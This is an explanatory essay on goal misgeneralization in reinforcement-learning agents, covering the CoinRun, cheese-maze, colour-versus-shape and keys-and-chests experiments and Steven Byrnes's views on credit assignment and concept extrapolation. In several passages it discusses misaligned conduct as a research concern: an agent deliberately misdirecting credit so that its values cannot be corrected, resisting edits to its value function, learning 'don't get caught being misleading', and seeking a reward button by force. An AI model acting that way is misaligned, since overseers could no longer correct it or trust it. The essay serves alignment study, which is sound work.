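| Visit | Predicted reward | Actual reward | Wall's value afterwards | Coin's value afterwards |
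|---|---|---|---|---|
| First in training | 0 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Second in training | 4 | 10 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Third in training | 6.4 | 10 | 5.88 | 1.96 |
| After many in training | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| First to an empty wall | 7.5 | 0 | 5.25 | 2.5 |
| Second to an empty wall | 5.25 | 0 | 3.68 | 2.5 |
| Third to an empty wall | 3.68 | 0 | 2.57 | 2.5 |
| Fourth to an empty wall | 2.57 | 0 | 1.80 | 2.5 |

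The wall always gains three times as much as the coin, so it ends up with three quarters of the 10 points. With no prediction error left, more training of the same kind won't change the split, even though only the coin causes the reward.

An early advantage can have an even larger effect. If the wall had already reached a value of 10 before the agent formed a concept of coins, there would be no prediction error left, so the coin would gain no value. Psychologists call this blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light will learn little about a sound that later accompanies the light. Byrnes thinks his "finders keepers" effect is related to blocking.

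### Four visits to an empty wall

The outlook is better if the agent keeps learning after deployment. Each unrewarded visit cuts the wall's remaining value by 30 percent. After three visits the wall is still worth slightly more than the coin. After the fourth its value has fallen to about 1.8, below the coin's 2.5, so an agent choosing between them would go for the coin.

The coin's learned value is still far below the reward of 10 for touching it. If the agent now collects coins away from any wall, each coin closes a tenth of the remaining gap, and it takes 20 coins to bring the value above 9. Until then, the agent may pass up coins for things that give less reward.

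All this assumes that the agent gets no reward at the wall. That seems safe in CoinRun, where only coins give reward, but it would be less safe if the agent's own prediction could produce the reward signal meant to check it. The actual reward would then equal the predicted reward, and the error would be zero however often the agent visited an empty wall. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes something like this in people who fear spiders. Just thinking of a spider sets off a strong bodily reaction, and nothing in the brain independently establishes that a garden spider doesn't warrant that reaction, so thousands of harmless encounters may leave the fear unchanged.

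The agent also has to notice that something is wrong. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let PPO agents in CoinRun ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking for help consistently improved the agents' performance. But agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after they had made mistakes.

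A value update also comes only after a mistake. In the example, this costs the agent four wasted trips.

An agent that notices the missing reward may still attribute it to the wrong thing. We can add a third concept to the example, "unfamiliar level", whose value starts at 0 and updates as fast as the wall's. Because this concept is present at every empty wall, its value falls by the same amount as the wall's. After the first visit, the wall is worth 5.25 and "unfamiliar level" is worth −2.25. With more visits, they approach 3.75 and −3.75, which add up to zero. The agent then correctly expects nothing from an empty wall in an unfamiliar level, and the updates stop. But the wall is still worth more than the coin, so the agent will still prefer the wall in a level that looks familiar. Under these assumptions, no number of visits to empty walls in unfamiliar levels would reverse that preference.

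The last assumption is that the agent still updates its values. A brain-like agent would do so by default, but Byrnes warns in *The technical alignment problem* that an agent able to reflect on its own motives could deliberately direct credit to the wrong concept. For instance, an agent that wanted to keep valuing walls could focus on something else whenever a wall brought less reward than expected.

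## The cheese maze: an agent that heads for the corner

Procgen also includes a maze game. A mouse starts in the bottom-left corner, and the agent controlling it sees the whole maze from above. Reaching a piece of cheese earns 10 points and ends the episode. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. Langosco and colleagues used this game to try out an idea from Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. In the test it could be anywhere, and the mouse ignored it and went to the top-right corner.

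This result resembles the one in CoinRun, but it's harder to explain as a simple habit of movement. A mouse that only favored up and right would get stuck in dead ends, so the network must have learned something about finding routes, which it used to reach the wrong place. The mazes also vary in size, so the corner isn't always at the same point in the image. The network may have learned to head for the corner because it is simpler to find than a piece of cheese, but that wasn't obvious in advance.

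### When the corner stopped guaranteeing cheese

The team then trained more mice with the cheese at a random spot inside a square region in the upper right of a 25-by-25 grid. They varied the region's side length from 1 to 16 squares. The cheese is always in the exact corner when the side length is 1, but usually elsewhere when it is 5, so a mouse that ran to the corner and stayed there would then miss most of its rewards.

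The researchers were surprised that the mice kept using the corner as a proxy even after it no longer predicted the reward perfectly. Mice trained with the cheese placed in larger regions did better when it could be anywhere, but they still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels had made a big difference. The results probably differ because of how far the cheese moved. A mouse can head for the upper right of the maze and look for cheese once it is close. With a region of size 5, this policy loses almost no reward in training, because the routes to the cheese and to the corner usually separate only near the end. The training mazes therefore rule out "go to the corner square" but barely count against "go to the upper right, then find the cheese". More generally, a training set can have many levels that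 expose one proxy but hardly any that expose a similar one. The sweep didn't test this explanation directly.

### An agent or a device?

A mouse that goes to the corner might be pursuing the corner, but it might also have memorized a sequence of turns or be following a rule such as turning whenever it meets a wall. Comparing agent and device explanations, which Langosco and colleagues tried on a small grid, is meant to separate these cases.

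To model the system as an agent, the researchers assumed that it heads for a goal square but sometimes moves at random. They treated all goal squares as equally plausible beforehand and averaged over every rate of random movement from 0 to 1, so an agent that made occasional mistakes would still count as one. To model the system as a device, they used fixed tables that give one move for each kind of cell directly ahead (empty, wall, start or goal), with the same allowance for random moves. Because such a device responds only to the cell ahead, it can't aim for a distant square.

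The table adds two kinds of successful path to the misgeneralizing and incapable paths described earlier. Lower numbers in its middle columns mean a better explanation.

| Path | Agent: −log probability | Device: −log probability | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Direct route to the training position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
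| Random moves until the path meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Direct route to the goal's new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The device explanation only narrowly beats the agent explanation for the policy that has lost its skill. This may be because whenever the policy comes across its memorized route, it follows the route straight to the goal, and looks like an agent while it does.

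The misgeneralizing path and the fully successful one get the same verdict, since both head straight for a square. Only the reward tells them apart, which is why the definition also requires a low score. To work out which square an agent was heading for, one can weigh the candidate goals against each other:

p(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) · η(R)

Here R is a candidate goal, τ is the path, and η(R) is how plausible that goal was before seeing the path. One path crosses many squares, so it leaves the goal uncertain, but several paths that start in different places and end at the same square leave little doubt that the square is the goal.

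The researchers scripted all of these paths and designed the misgeneralizing one to match what their trained mice did. The exercise therefore confirms that the definition sorts clean examples correctly, but it adds no evidence about the mice themselves. The calculation also assigns each path a single goal. A mouse that went to the cheese in one maze and to the corner in the next, as at least one of the trained mice does, would count as an agent both times, with a different goal each time.

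### Cheese in some mazes, the corner in others

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) analyzed the network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with a cheese region of size 5. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. They ran it on 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the agent had to choose between the route to the cheese and the route to the corner. They call the square where the two routes separate the decision square.

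The mouse reached the cheese in about 71 percent of these mazes, so it would be inaccurate to say that this network ignores the cheese. That description better fits the networks trained with regions of size 1 and 2, which didn't pursue cheese outside the upper-right area. Apparently a mouse learns to pursue distant cheese only if it had to do some searching for cheese in training.

Mini and colleagues then tried to predict which way the mouse would go. They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several measurements. Three distances turned out to be useful:

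- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was more likely to get the cheese when each distance was short. Predictions based on all three distances were right for 82.4 percent of the mazes not used in the fitting. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 percent of the time, so using the distances removed more than a third of the errors. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, because the policy's moves are partly random and the team ran each maze only once.

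The evidence for the three effects is not equally strong. Dropping the distance between cheese and corner cut the accuracy to 75.9 percent, while dropping either of the others lowered it by less than one point. The number of steps has separate support, because a longer route made the mouse far less likely to pursue the cheese even when the team kept the other distances the same. The evidence is weakest for the straight-line distance to the cheese, which correlates so strongly with the number of steps (0.886) that a regression can easily confuse the two. When Mini and colleagues repeated the analysis on 13 networks with region sizes from 3 to 15, the other two effects had the same direction in every network, but the effect of straight-line distance disappeared in three and reversed in another.

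### A map of the cheese inside the network

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels. Each is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, called activations, whose layout roughly matches the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found 11 that track the cheese's location. In channel 55, for example, the activations are positive where the cheese is, and this positive area moves with the cheese.

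To check that the mouse uses this information, the researchers replaced the activations in these 11 channels with activations from a different maze. The most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese. A stricter version of this test, averaged over every square of 30 mazes, showed a smaller difference than the researchers would have expected if the channels carried only the cheese's position.

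The researchers also steered the mouse by editing the network's activations. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5 often sent the mouse past the real cheese to the matching part of the maze. This worked best for targets near the route to the top-right corner and often failed elsewhere. To measure their control, the researchers took the geometric mean of the probability, at each step, that the mouse would follow the direct route to the target. In 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.647 per step, a mouse would follow a ten-step route exactly about 1.3% of the time, although it might still arrive by a less direct path. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also track cheese in ways the team didn't find.

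A second technique works without finding the right channel. The researchers recorded the whole layer's activations with cheese in the maze and again without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector while the mouse moved made it much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They built a similar vector for the top-right corner, which drew the mouse there when added but had no effect when subtracted. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time produced both effects.

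Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal, but channel 55 may only record where the cheese is. A hungry person who is told that the food is in the other room will walk there without any change in their desires. Several of the results fit this simpler reading. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A vector taken from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its old position. Adding the vector also didn't make the mouse keener, as it should have if the vector stood for the strength of a desire. A mouse that can already see the cheese gains nothing from a second signal that it is there.

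The best reply is that this network has no separate place for desires. The same channels that mark the cheese feed the circuits that move the mouse toward the mark, so the distinction between believing and wanting may not apply to this network. The distinction does apply to a brain-like agent, which keeps its beliefs in the world model and its values in the value function. If someone gave such an agent a false belief about where the cheese is, it would discover the mistake on arrival, but if they raised the value it attaches to the corner, seeing the corner would not reveal any mistake.

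The ease of finding channel 55 may not carry over either. The researchers could spot it by eye because the cheese has a position in the maze and the channel is roughly a map of the maze. A concept such as honesty has no position, so it would not show up as a bright spot on a grid.

### Several goals, or one that takes distance into account?

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues multiple context-dependent goals, and they suggest that this may be a good way to understand policy networks in general. Their interpretation fits shard theory, a view of how agents form values. Alexander Matt Turner, who supervised the project, helped develop the theory. It holds that training builds up many partial influences on decisions, called shards, each strongest in situations like those in which it earned reward.

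In the training mazes, the cheese was always close to the corner, and the mouse was always close to the cheese just before getting it. Shard theory predicts that the pull of the cheese should weaken as a maze departs from this pattern, and the pull did weaken with distance. The theory can also account for the sweep's result with a region of size 5. Going to the corner doesn't earn full reward in training at that size, so we can't explain the result by saying that the mouse picked the wrong one of two goals that fit its rewards equally well. But an agent drawn partly to the corner and partly to the cheese could still do well in training, since the first influence would bring it to the area and the second would take it to the cheese.

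But behavior can change while goals stay the same. Someone who likes two restaurants equally may eat at whichever is closer that evening. A mouse that always valued the cheese and the corner by the same amounts, and had some preference for getting things sooner, would also choose the cheese more often when it was near.

This simpler account has two problems. First, the discount factor in training was 0.999, which reduces the value of a reward 20 steps away by only about 2 percent. Distance should have made little difference unless the mouse valued the cheese and the corner almost equally, or had learned to discount later rewards much more steeply than its training called for. Second, only the number of steps should matter to a mouse that discounts later rewards, since straight-line distance doesn't delay anything. This second problem would be a strong argument against the account if there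 were better evidence that the straight-line distance to the cheese matters.

The distance between the cheese and the corner is the strongest predictor of whether the mouse reaches the cheese, but a single fixed goal could produce the same pattern. Suppose that goal assigns a little value to every step the mouse spends near the corner and a bonus to touching the cheese. The mouse would then lose little value by fetching cheese near the corner, but fetching distant cheese would keep it away from the corner for many steps.

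The label "corner" is also imprecise. In some mazes the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner, and it often stopped short of the corner even when heading that way. The experiment gives good evidence that no single destination accounts for this network's behavior and that the maze's layout predicts a good part of it. The evidence for the wider claim about policy networks comes from one small family of networks in one game.

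### Training on the mazes where the mouse does worst

If the mouse's goal depends on which mazes it meets in training, one remedy is to choose better mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues choose them using regret, the agent's shortfall from the best possible score in a level. Ordinary training maximizes the average score over a fixed set of levels, whereas minimax-regret training aims to minimize the agent's largest regret over all levels. A program called the adversary picks the high-regret levels for training.

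The paper proves a guarantee for this rule. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within ε of that, the policy's regret is at most ε in every level, so its average regret is at most ε in any mixture of those levels, including mixtures nobody anticipated. A mouse that always goes to the corner can't meet this condition for small ε, because its regret is large in any solvable maze where the cheese is far from the corner, however rare such mazes are in training.

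Regret is a better target for the adversary than a low score. An adversary that looked for low scores could choose mazes in which walls cut off the cheese, and training there would teach the mouse nothing because every policy scores zero. Regret in such a maze is also zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret would not favor it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training for the best worst-case score can leave goal misgeneralization in place when some levels offer little reward to any policy.

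The adversary has to find levels where the agent's regret is high. In the simpler of the two methods tested, it samples new levels, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores those with the highest regret for training. The level-editing method also makes small random changes to stored levels. When the adversary can't calculate the best possible score exactly, it uses the highest score the agent has reached in that level.

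The task where every regret-based method coped with 1 percent of distinguishing levels was a cheese maze with the corner at the top left. The team also tested one mouse per setting on 122 copies of a single maze, each with the cheese in a different place. With better training methods or a larger share of distinguishing levels, the mouse found the cheese in more of these positions. Success spread gradually across the maze, which fits the graded effect of distance in the older network.

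When every training maze had the cheese in the corner, the standard versions failed to prevent misgeneralization, because the adversary could only replay levels it had seen and their random changes never moved the cheese out of the corner. Another version, whose changes could move it, prevented the failure even then. That is encouraging, but someone had to decide that the program could move the cheese. For a real task, the designers would have to guess which features that occur together in training might not do so later. The paper suggests simulators and learned world models as sources of varied situations, and also suggests that more capable systems should make better adversaries.

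The estimate of the best possible score can also be wrong. If the agent has never reached the cheese in some maze, its best score there is zero, and so is its estimated regret. The adversary may then discard the maze the agent most needs to train on. A learning agent without an outside adversary has a similar problem, since it can't tell from its own history that a higher score was possible.

### Corner first, then cheese

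A brain-like agent also seems likely to develop mixed values like those of the maze network. Its value function attaches value to whatever concepts predicted reward, and with a region of size 5, both the cheese and the upper right of the maze predicted it. Context should matter too, if only because the agent is more likely to think of nearby cheese when it considers what to do.

The maze network weighs its two values, cheese and the corner, against each other at each move. A planner would instead score whole plans, and a single plan can include both.

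Suppose a planning agent values the cheese at 6 and the corner at 4, and knows that touching the cheese ends the episode. Visiting the corner and then the cheese is worth almost 10 to it, compared with 6 for going straight to the cheese, so it visits the corner first. With a discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 40 steps would reduce its actual reward by only about 4 percent, and it would still get the cheese every time. The odd route would be the only sign that it values the corner, until it met a situation in which it couldn't reach both.

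Minimax-regret training might not remove this attachment. A 4 percent loss is within the tolerance of a realistic training run, so the adversary would have to find mazes with much longer detours. At 200 extra steps, the loss is about 18 percent, which would be easier to detect and correct.

The agent could lose its attachment to the corner through experience after deployment, depending on when it updates its values. Suppose it updates as it goes along, with a learning rate of 0.5. When it leaves the corner without a reward, it lowers the corner's value from 4 to 2. When it reaches the cheese, it gets a reward of 10 and raises the cheese's value from 6 to 8. After two more trips, the corner is worth 0.5 and the cheese 9.5, so the agent soon has little reason to make the detour.

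The agent might instead treat "corner, then cheese" as one plan and compare the total reward with what it predicted. It expected 10 and got 10, so there is no error and nothing changes, and the detour becomes a superstition that every trip seems to confirm. The agent's world model may correctly predict that the cheese would be just as rewarding without the detour. But that knowledge wouldn't lower the value of the corner, and as long as the agent likes going there, it has no reason to skip it.

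## The yellow gem and the red line: which feature of the goal was learned

In CoinRun and the cheese maze, the agents learned a place or a direction instead of an object. In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line and put it in a random spot in every training maze, so the agent had to find it by its appearance rather than by its location. In place of the yellow line, each test maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, both in random spots.

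The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it went for the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102), not counting cases where it had to pass through the red line to get there.

Whether the agent was wrong to choose the yellow gem depends on what the designers wanted. "Go to yellow things" and "go to lines" are both consistent with every reward the agent received in training. In CoinRun, the reward rule still applies in the test, because it rewards touching the coin wherever the coin is. But a rule that rewards touching a yellow line doesn't determine whether a yellow gem or a red line is the better substitute. Langosco and colleagues therefore count the result as goal misgeneralization only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines.

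A follow-up study found a stranger explanation for the agent's preference for color than the one we might expect, that color is already in the pixels whereas a network has to learn to recognize shapes.

### What the agent could see

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found a problem with the original test. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks the image to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line in about half of them and the gem in only about 20 percent. The original agent must often have chosen between a gem it could see and a line it couldn't, so the 89 percent is weak evidence that it preferred color to shape.

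They built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends, and objects in pure colors that stayed visible. Touching either object ended the episode. A training run took 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, which let them train over 1,000 agents. Within each group of agents, they changed only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on.

Each agent then played 1,000 levels per test. Trained agents took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20 percent of the time, so the researchers counted reaching an object 80 percent of the time as a full preference for it.

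Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, and several had no preference. But when a green line replaced the red one, many agents chose the line over the gem. A general preference for color can't explain this, because neither line is yellow.

The way the image encodes color seems to explain this result. Every pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green with no blue. An agent can therefore detect a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel, or both.

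In a maze with a black background, an agent that uses only the green channel can't distinguish a green line from the yellow line it saw in training. It should go for the green line over the yellow gem, which has the wrong shape. A red line is invisible in the green channel, so when the line is red, the agent should go for the gem. The same agent would seem to care about shape in the first test and color in the second. An agent that uses only the red channel should do the opposite.

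To test the idea, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. The agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line, and many had no strong preference. Those that favored the green line also tended to favor the yellow gem over the red line, as the explanation predicts. The preference between the two lines accounted for a little over half of the variation in the preference between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56), so other factors mattered too. For example, one agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape.

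Another experiment fits less well. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel carries information about the goal. A yellow line looks the same as a red one in that channel, so these agents should have chosen a yellow line over a red gem. About half chose the gem, and the researchers don't explain why. Perhaps some agents avoided the yellow line because it contains green. In other tests, agents from this group seemed to avoid green and blue lines, and the researchers suggest that the agents may have mistaken those lines for walls.

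### One agent in 512

Agents within a group had the same reward and training procedure, but their preferences differed because of the seed. To look for rarer differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. Exactly one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines in a single channel's color.

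A designer who trained ten agents this way would have about a 2 percent chance of getting one that preferred the white gem. The paper warns that an explanation of one trained network's behavior may not hold after retraining with another seed. It also acknowledges that such small mazes may not teach an agent any general notion of color or shape. In 2026, researchers found that shape outweighed color in other networks.

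A brain-like agent would probably notice both objects, since a world model that ignored the red channel would keep mispredicting red things. Credit assignment would still have to divide the reward between "yellow" and "line", and small differences in early experience could change the split. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes makes a similar point about agents that lock in their own desires at some stage. The desires they lock in depend on which they acquired first, which may depend on details of the training environment or even the random seed. He calls this path-dependence and considers it a minor problem compared with concept extrapolation.

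### When the features separate

Concept extrapolation means deciding how a valued concept applies when its familiar features no longer occur together. The gem and the line are a small example. If a brain-like agent can touch both objects, and the reward function rewards the right one, the agent will learn from experience which one is right. But some choices are irreversible, and in others the designers may have switched off value updates to prevent specification gaming. In those cases the agent has to rely on the concept it already has.

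People usually want an AI to value things like helpfulness or human flourishing. Byrnes describes such concepts as fuzzy bundles of associations that shift as the agent learns. His example is an agent that values corrigibility, roughly the disposition to help its supervisors and leave them in control, and must decide whether to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. The plan fits some connotations of corrigibility and clashes with others.

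A person facing a case like this would consider it from different angles and see how each one felt, drawing on innate social drives each time. Byrnes isn't sure what an agent without those drives would do. It might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also discard the confused concept and build new ones that start with no value, which would leave it indifferent.

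He thinks people underestimate this problem because the concept of "flourishing" seems to extend to new cases better than it really does. The word is partly a synonym for "good", so when people ask whether a strange future would count as flourishing, they are largely asking whether it seems good to them. An AI that has learned the concept as a pattern has no access to those human reactions, and could make mistakes that look obvious to us.

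One objection is that language models already give sensible answers about whether a science-fiction scenario counts as flourishing. Byrnes replies that such scenarios aren't really new to them, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. A commenter on the post disagrees with him about where moral judgment comes from, arguing that much of morality is culture that people first learn as part of their world model and later come to feel. The commenter points out that for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, even among people who saw slaves suffer every day.

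That example weakens the case for relying on innate drives, since people with much the same drives extended compassion very differently in different centuries. If the commenter is right, an AI could learn much of what it needs from human culture. It would still have to come to value what it learned, which the commenter says people do by absorbing the ideas through long exposure.

### When the concept itself is replaced

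An agent's values can become unclear even if it never meets a strange object. In an ontological crisis, it has to rebuild part of its world model on a new foundation, and the new model may not contain a concept the agent valued.

As a toy example, suppose a brain-like agent values "yellow" at 6 and "line" at 4, and adds these values to judge an object. It then learns that yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green light. The table gives three ways its values might carry over.

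| What happens to the value of "yellow" | Yellow line | Yellow gem | Red line |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps the old concept and its value | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Red light and green light inherit 3 each | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Red light and green light start at 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

In the second case, the agent switches from preferring the gem to preferring the red line, although it has received no reward and every yellow line is worth the same as before. More training on yellow lines wouldn't reverse the switch, because the agent already correctly predicts the reward of 10 it gets from them.

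In the third case, ordinary training does change the agent's values. The agent expects 4 from a yellow line and gets 10. If red light, green light and "line" share the error equally, their values become 2, 2 and 6. The yellow line is then worth 10 again, but the gem is worth 4 and the red line 8. So the agent would value yellow lines as much as it used to without regaining its old preference between the gem and the red line, and testing it only on yellow lines would not reveal the difference.

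In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes gives the example of an agent whose goal is to do what its human supervisor wants. At first it thinks of the supervisor as a single rational agent, and the goal seems clear. Later it learns that the supervisor has contradictory desires that change with context, and a brain made of neurons, and it is no longer obvious what the phrase "what the supervisor wants" refers to.

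Nobody can tell in advance when such a crisis will come. Byrnes imagines an agent that has been scrupulously helpful for seven years, while its supervisors have gradually trusted it with more autonomy. It then reads a philosophy book, adopts panpsychism (the view that everything has a mind), and no longer values human lives above rocks. Its seven years of good behavior would be poor evidence of what it values under the new worldview.

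A better world model may especially undermine the concepts that designers most want an agent to value. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, suggests that people intuitively distinguish counsel from manipulation by treating a person's will as a cause that has no cause itself. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the action back to Bob's will and conclude that he manipulated Ahmed. But every desire has earlier causes in a person's biology and surroundings. The better an AI can model those causes, the less sense the distinction makes.

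The concept might survive in a more rigorous form. Temperature, for instance, is useful to observers who can't track every particle, and perhaps agency is likewise useful to observers who can predict someone's ends but not the steps they will take. Byrnes answers that this definition wouldn't rule out manipulation. If an AI brainwashed someone into wanting paperclips, that person could still pursue them in clever and surprising ways, and would still count as an agent. He also considers an AI that doesn't care what people end up wanting. This comes closer to the intuition, but he doubts that such an AI could explain anything difficult, because a good explainer has to care whether the listener understands, and new beliefs tend to change desires.

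### Listing the possible goals

Designers could have an agent list several interpretations of its reward and find out which one they meant, instead of trusting it to extend its concept correctly. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues at Aligned AI tried this in *CoinRun* with a method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). Armstrong had earlier used the term "model splintering" for cases where the world changes so much that old concepts and definitions stop working.

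After the usual training with the coin at the right end, the agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places and received no reward. It moved mainly right and saved images from the first 50 steps. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin. A person could then look at one high-scoring image for each candidate and pick the candidate whose image showed the intended goal. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

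In the test, a simple policy that always moved or jumped to the right got the coin in 55.5 percent of levels, and a standard agent got it in 59.1 percent. The ACE agent got it in 71.7 percent. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. A "prudent" agent, which had no human answer and maximized the average of the two candidates, got the coin in 65.4 percent of levels.

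The improvement is substantial, and giving a single answer takes a human very little effort. Still, the agent missed the coin in 28 percent of levels, so the paper's claim to have solved the CoinRun problem is too strong. The company tested its own method on one game, and outsiders would find the result hard to check because ACE is proprietary.

The method also fails if the intended goal is not among the candidates, however many answers it gets. One yes-or-no answer is enough to choose between two candidates, and ten are enough for about a thousand. In CoinRun, the 50 unrewarded levels had already separated the coin from the wall before ACE generated its candidates. A brain-like agent might be able to imagine such levels with its world model, but it would have to think of separating the relevant features and have some reason to ask about them.

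An agent can average the candidate goals instead of asking which one was intended, but this works only when it can do reasonably well by both. In the mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, touching either object ends the episode. An agent that gave equal weight to color and shape would score the yellow gem and the red line the same, so it would have no basis for choosing between them.

### Understanding an intention and adopting it

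The natural abstraction hypothesis is a reason to hope that a capable brain-like agent will have the intended concept. It says that the structure of the world favors certain high-level concepts, so very different learners should converge on many of the same ones. The alignment researcher John Wentworth discusses it in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). If the hypothesis is right, an agent that learns enough about people will end up with something close to their concept of helpfulness. That would be an advantage over a maze network that may never have represented lines as such.

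But an agent can understand what its designers intended without wanting it. Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander. Aliens prove that they created human beings and meant them to eat their own children, but made a mistake. They offer to correct it. People would understand what the aliens intended but would still fight them.

Likewise, an agent that valued yellow could read its designers' notes, learn that they had wanted it to collect lines, and still keep collecting yellow gems. Its new knowledge would help the designers only if it already valued doing what they meant. Byrnes thinks it is probably possible to build an agent with that desire, but that creating the desire raises the same problem. For example, if the designers pressed a reward button whenever the agent adopted their intentions, it might learn to value getting the button pressed, by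 force if necessary.

Wentworth has argued that an agent might learn the intended concept because it is simpler. Byrnes discusses this proposal, which Wentworth called "alignment by default", in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. An accurate model of human values would fit the training data fairly well. A model of how people collected the data, including their mistakes, would fit better but be more complicated. With enough noise in training, the agent might learn the simpler model.

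Byrnes doubts that the intended concept is always simpler. "Don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require a model of what the other person believes. He expects an agent to learn "don't get caught" first, because it connects directly to something the agent can observe, which is people getting annoyed. If so, the agent would learn the wrong goal from the first update, and stopping training early wouldn't help.

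A good concept could still make the designers' job easier. An agent that learned about the world before its main reward training would already have a concept of honesty when the rewards arrived, though the rewards could still be ambiguous. Byrnes has also proposed the more direct method of finding a concept such as "human flourishing" inside the agent and editing the value function to give it a very high valence. In the maze, designers could give "line" a high value and "yellow" none, without having to find a reward history that separated the two. This would require good tools for identifying concepts, and the agent would have to form a suitable concept before it became able and willing to resist the edit.

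Byrnes has become more pessimistic about this plan since he proposed it in 2023, mainly because of concept extrapolation. The edit determines which concept the agent values now, but the concept can change as the agent learns. Some researchers hope to find concepts so precise that they would keep their meaning through any change in the agent's world model. Byrnes doesn't consider that hopeless, but he knows of no concept that is precise enough, safe for a powerful agent to pursue single-mindedly, and useful for protecting society against other, uncontrolled AIs. Such a concept would have to stay precise in every future the agent could bring about, and present-day concepts might not apply clearly to a world with radically new technology.

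Researchers disagree about how bad the resulting failures would be. Some expect an agent with a badly extrapolated concept to deceive people and eventually kill them. Others expect it to go wrong gradually, or to produce a future that is good but much worse than it could have been. Byrnes leans toward expecting the more blatant failures, partly because he thinks many common-sense ideas about what is good rest on confused concepts that a better understanding of the world would undermine, though he admits he has no crisp argument for this.

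## Keys and chests: an agent that collects more keys than it can use

The agent needs a key to open a treasure chest and get its reward, whereas the wall in CoinRun and the corner in the cheese maze were only nearby when the agent got its reward. In 2019, Matthew Barnett proposed a game to test whether an agent trained to open chests would come to pursue keys instead. Langosco and colleagues later built a version of it from one of the Procgen games.

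The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. When it touches a key, it adds the key to an inventory displayed in the top-right corner of the screen. When it touches a chest while holding a key, it opens the chest and uses up one key. Only opening a chest gives a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless.

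In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it tried to reach the keys in the inventory display and spent the rest of the episode on this instead of opening the remaining chests. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

The agent's detours are better evidence than its much lower score in the test levels than in training, because a level with fewer chests may simply have less reward to offer. As a stricter check, Barnett had suggested programming one agent to collect keys as efficiently as possible and another to open chests as efficiently as possible, then seeing which one the trained agent resembled. Without such a comparison, "collect all the keys, then finish the chests" describes the detours about as well as a goal of collecting keys does.

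The agent's attempts to reach the inventory are harder to explain as part of a sensible plan, because it already had those keys. It was presumably responding to how keys look. In training it could nearly always find a chest to open, so it probably seldom saw a full inventory and had little chance to learn that it couldn't reach the keys shown there.

### Why the agent learned to pursue keys

The number of chests an agent can open is

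chests opened = the smaller of (keys collected, chests reached)

The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so each extra key let the agent open another chest and earn another reward. Collecting every key was therefore the right policy, and it became wrong only in the test levels, which had more keys than chests.

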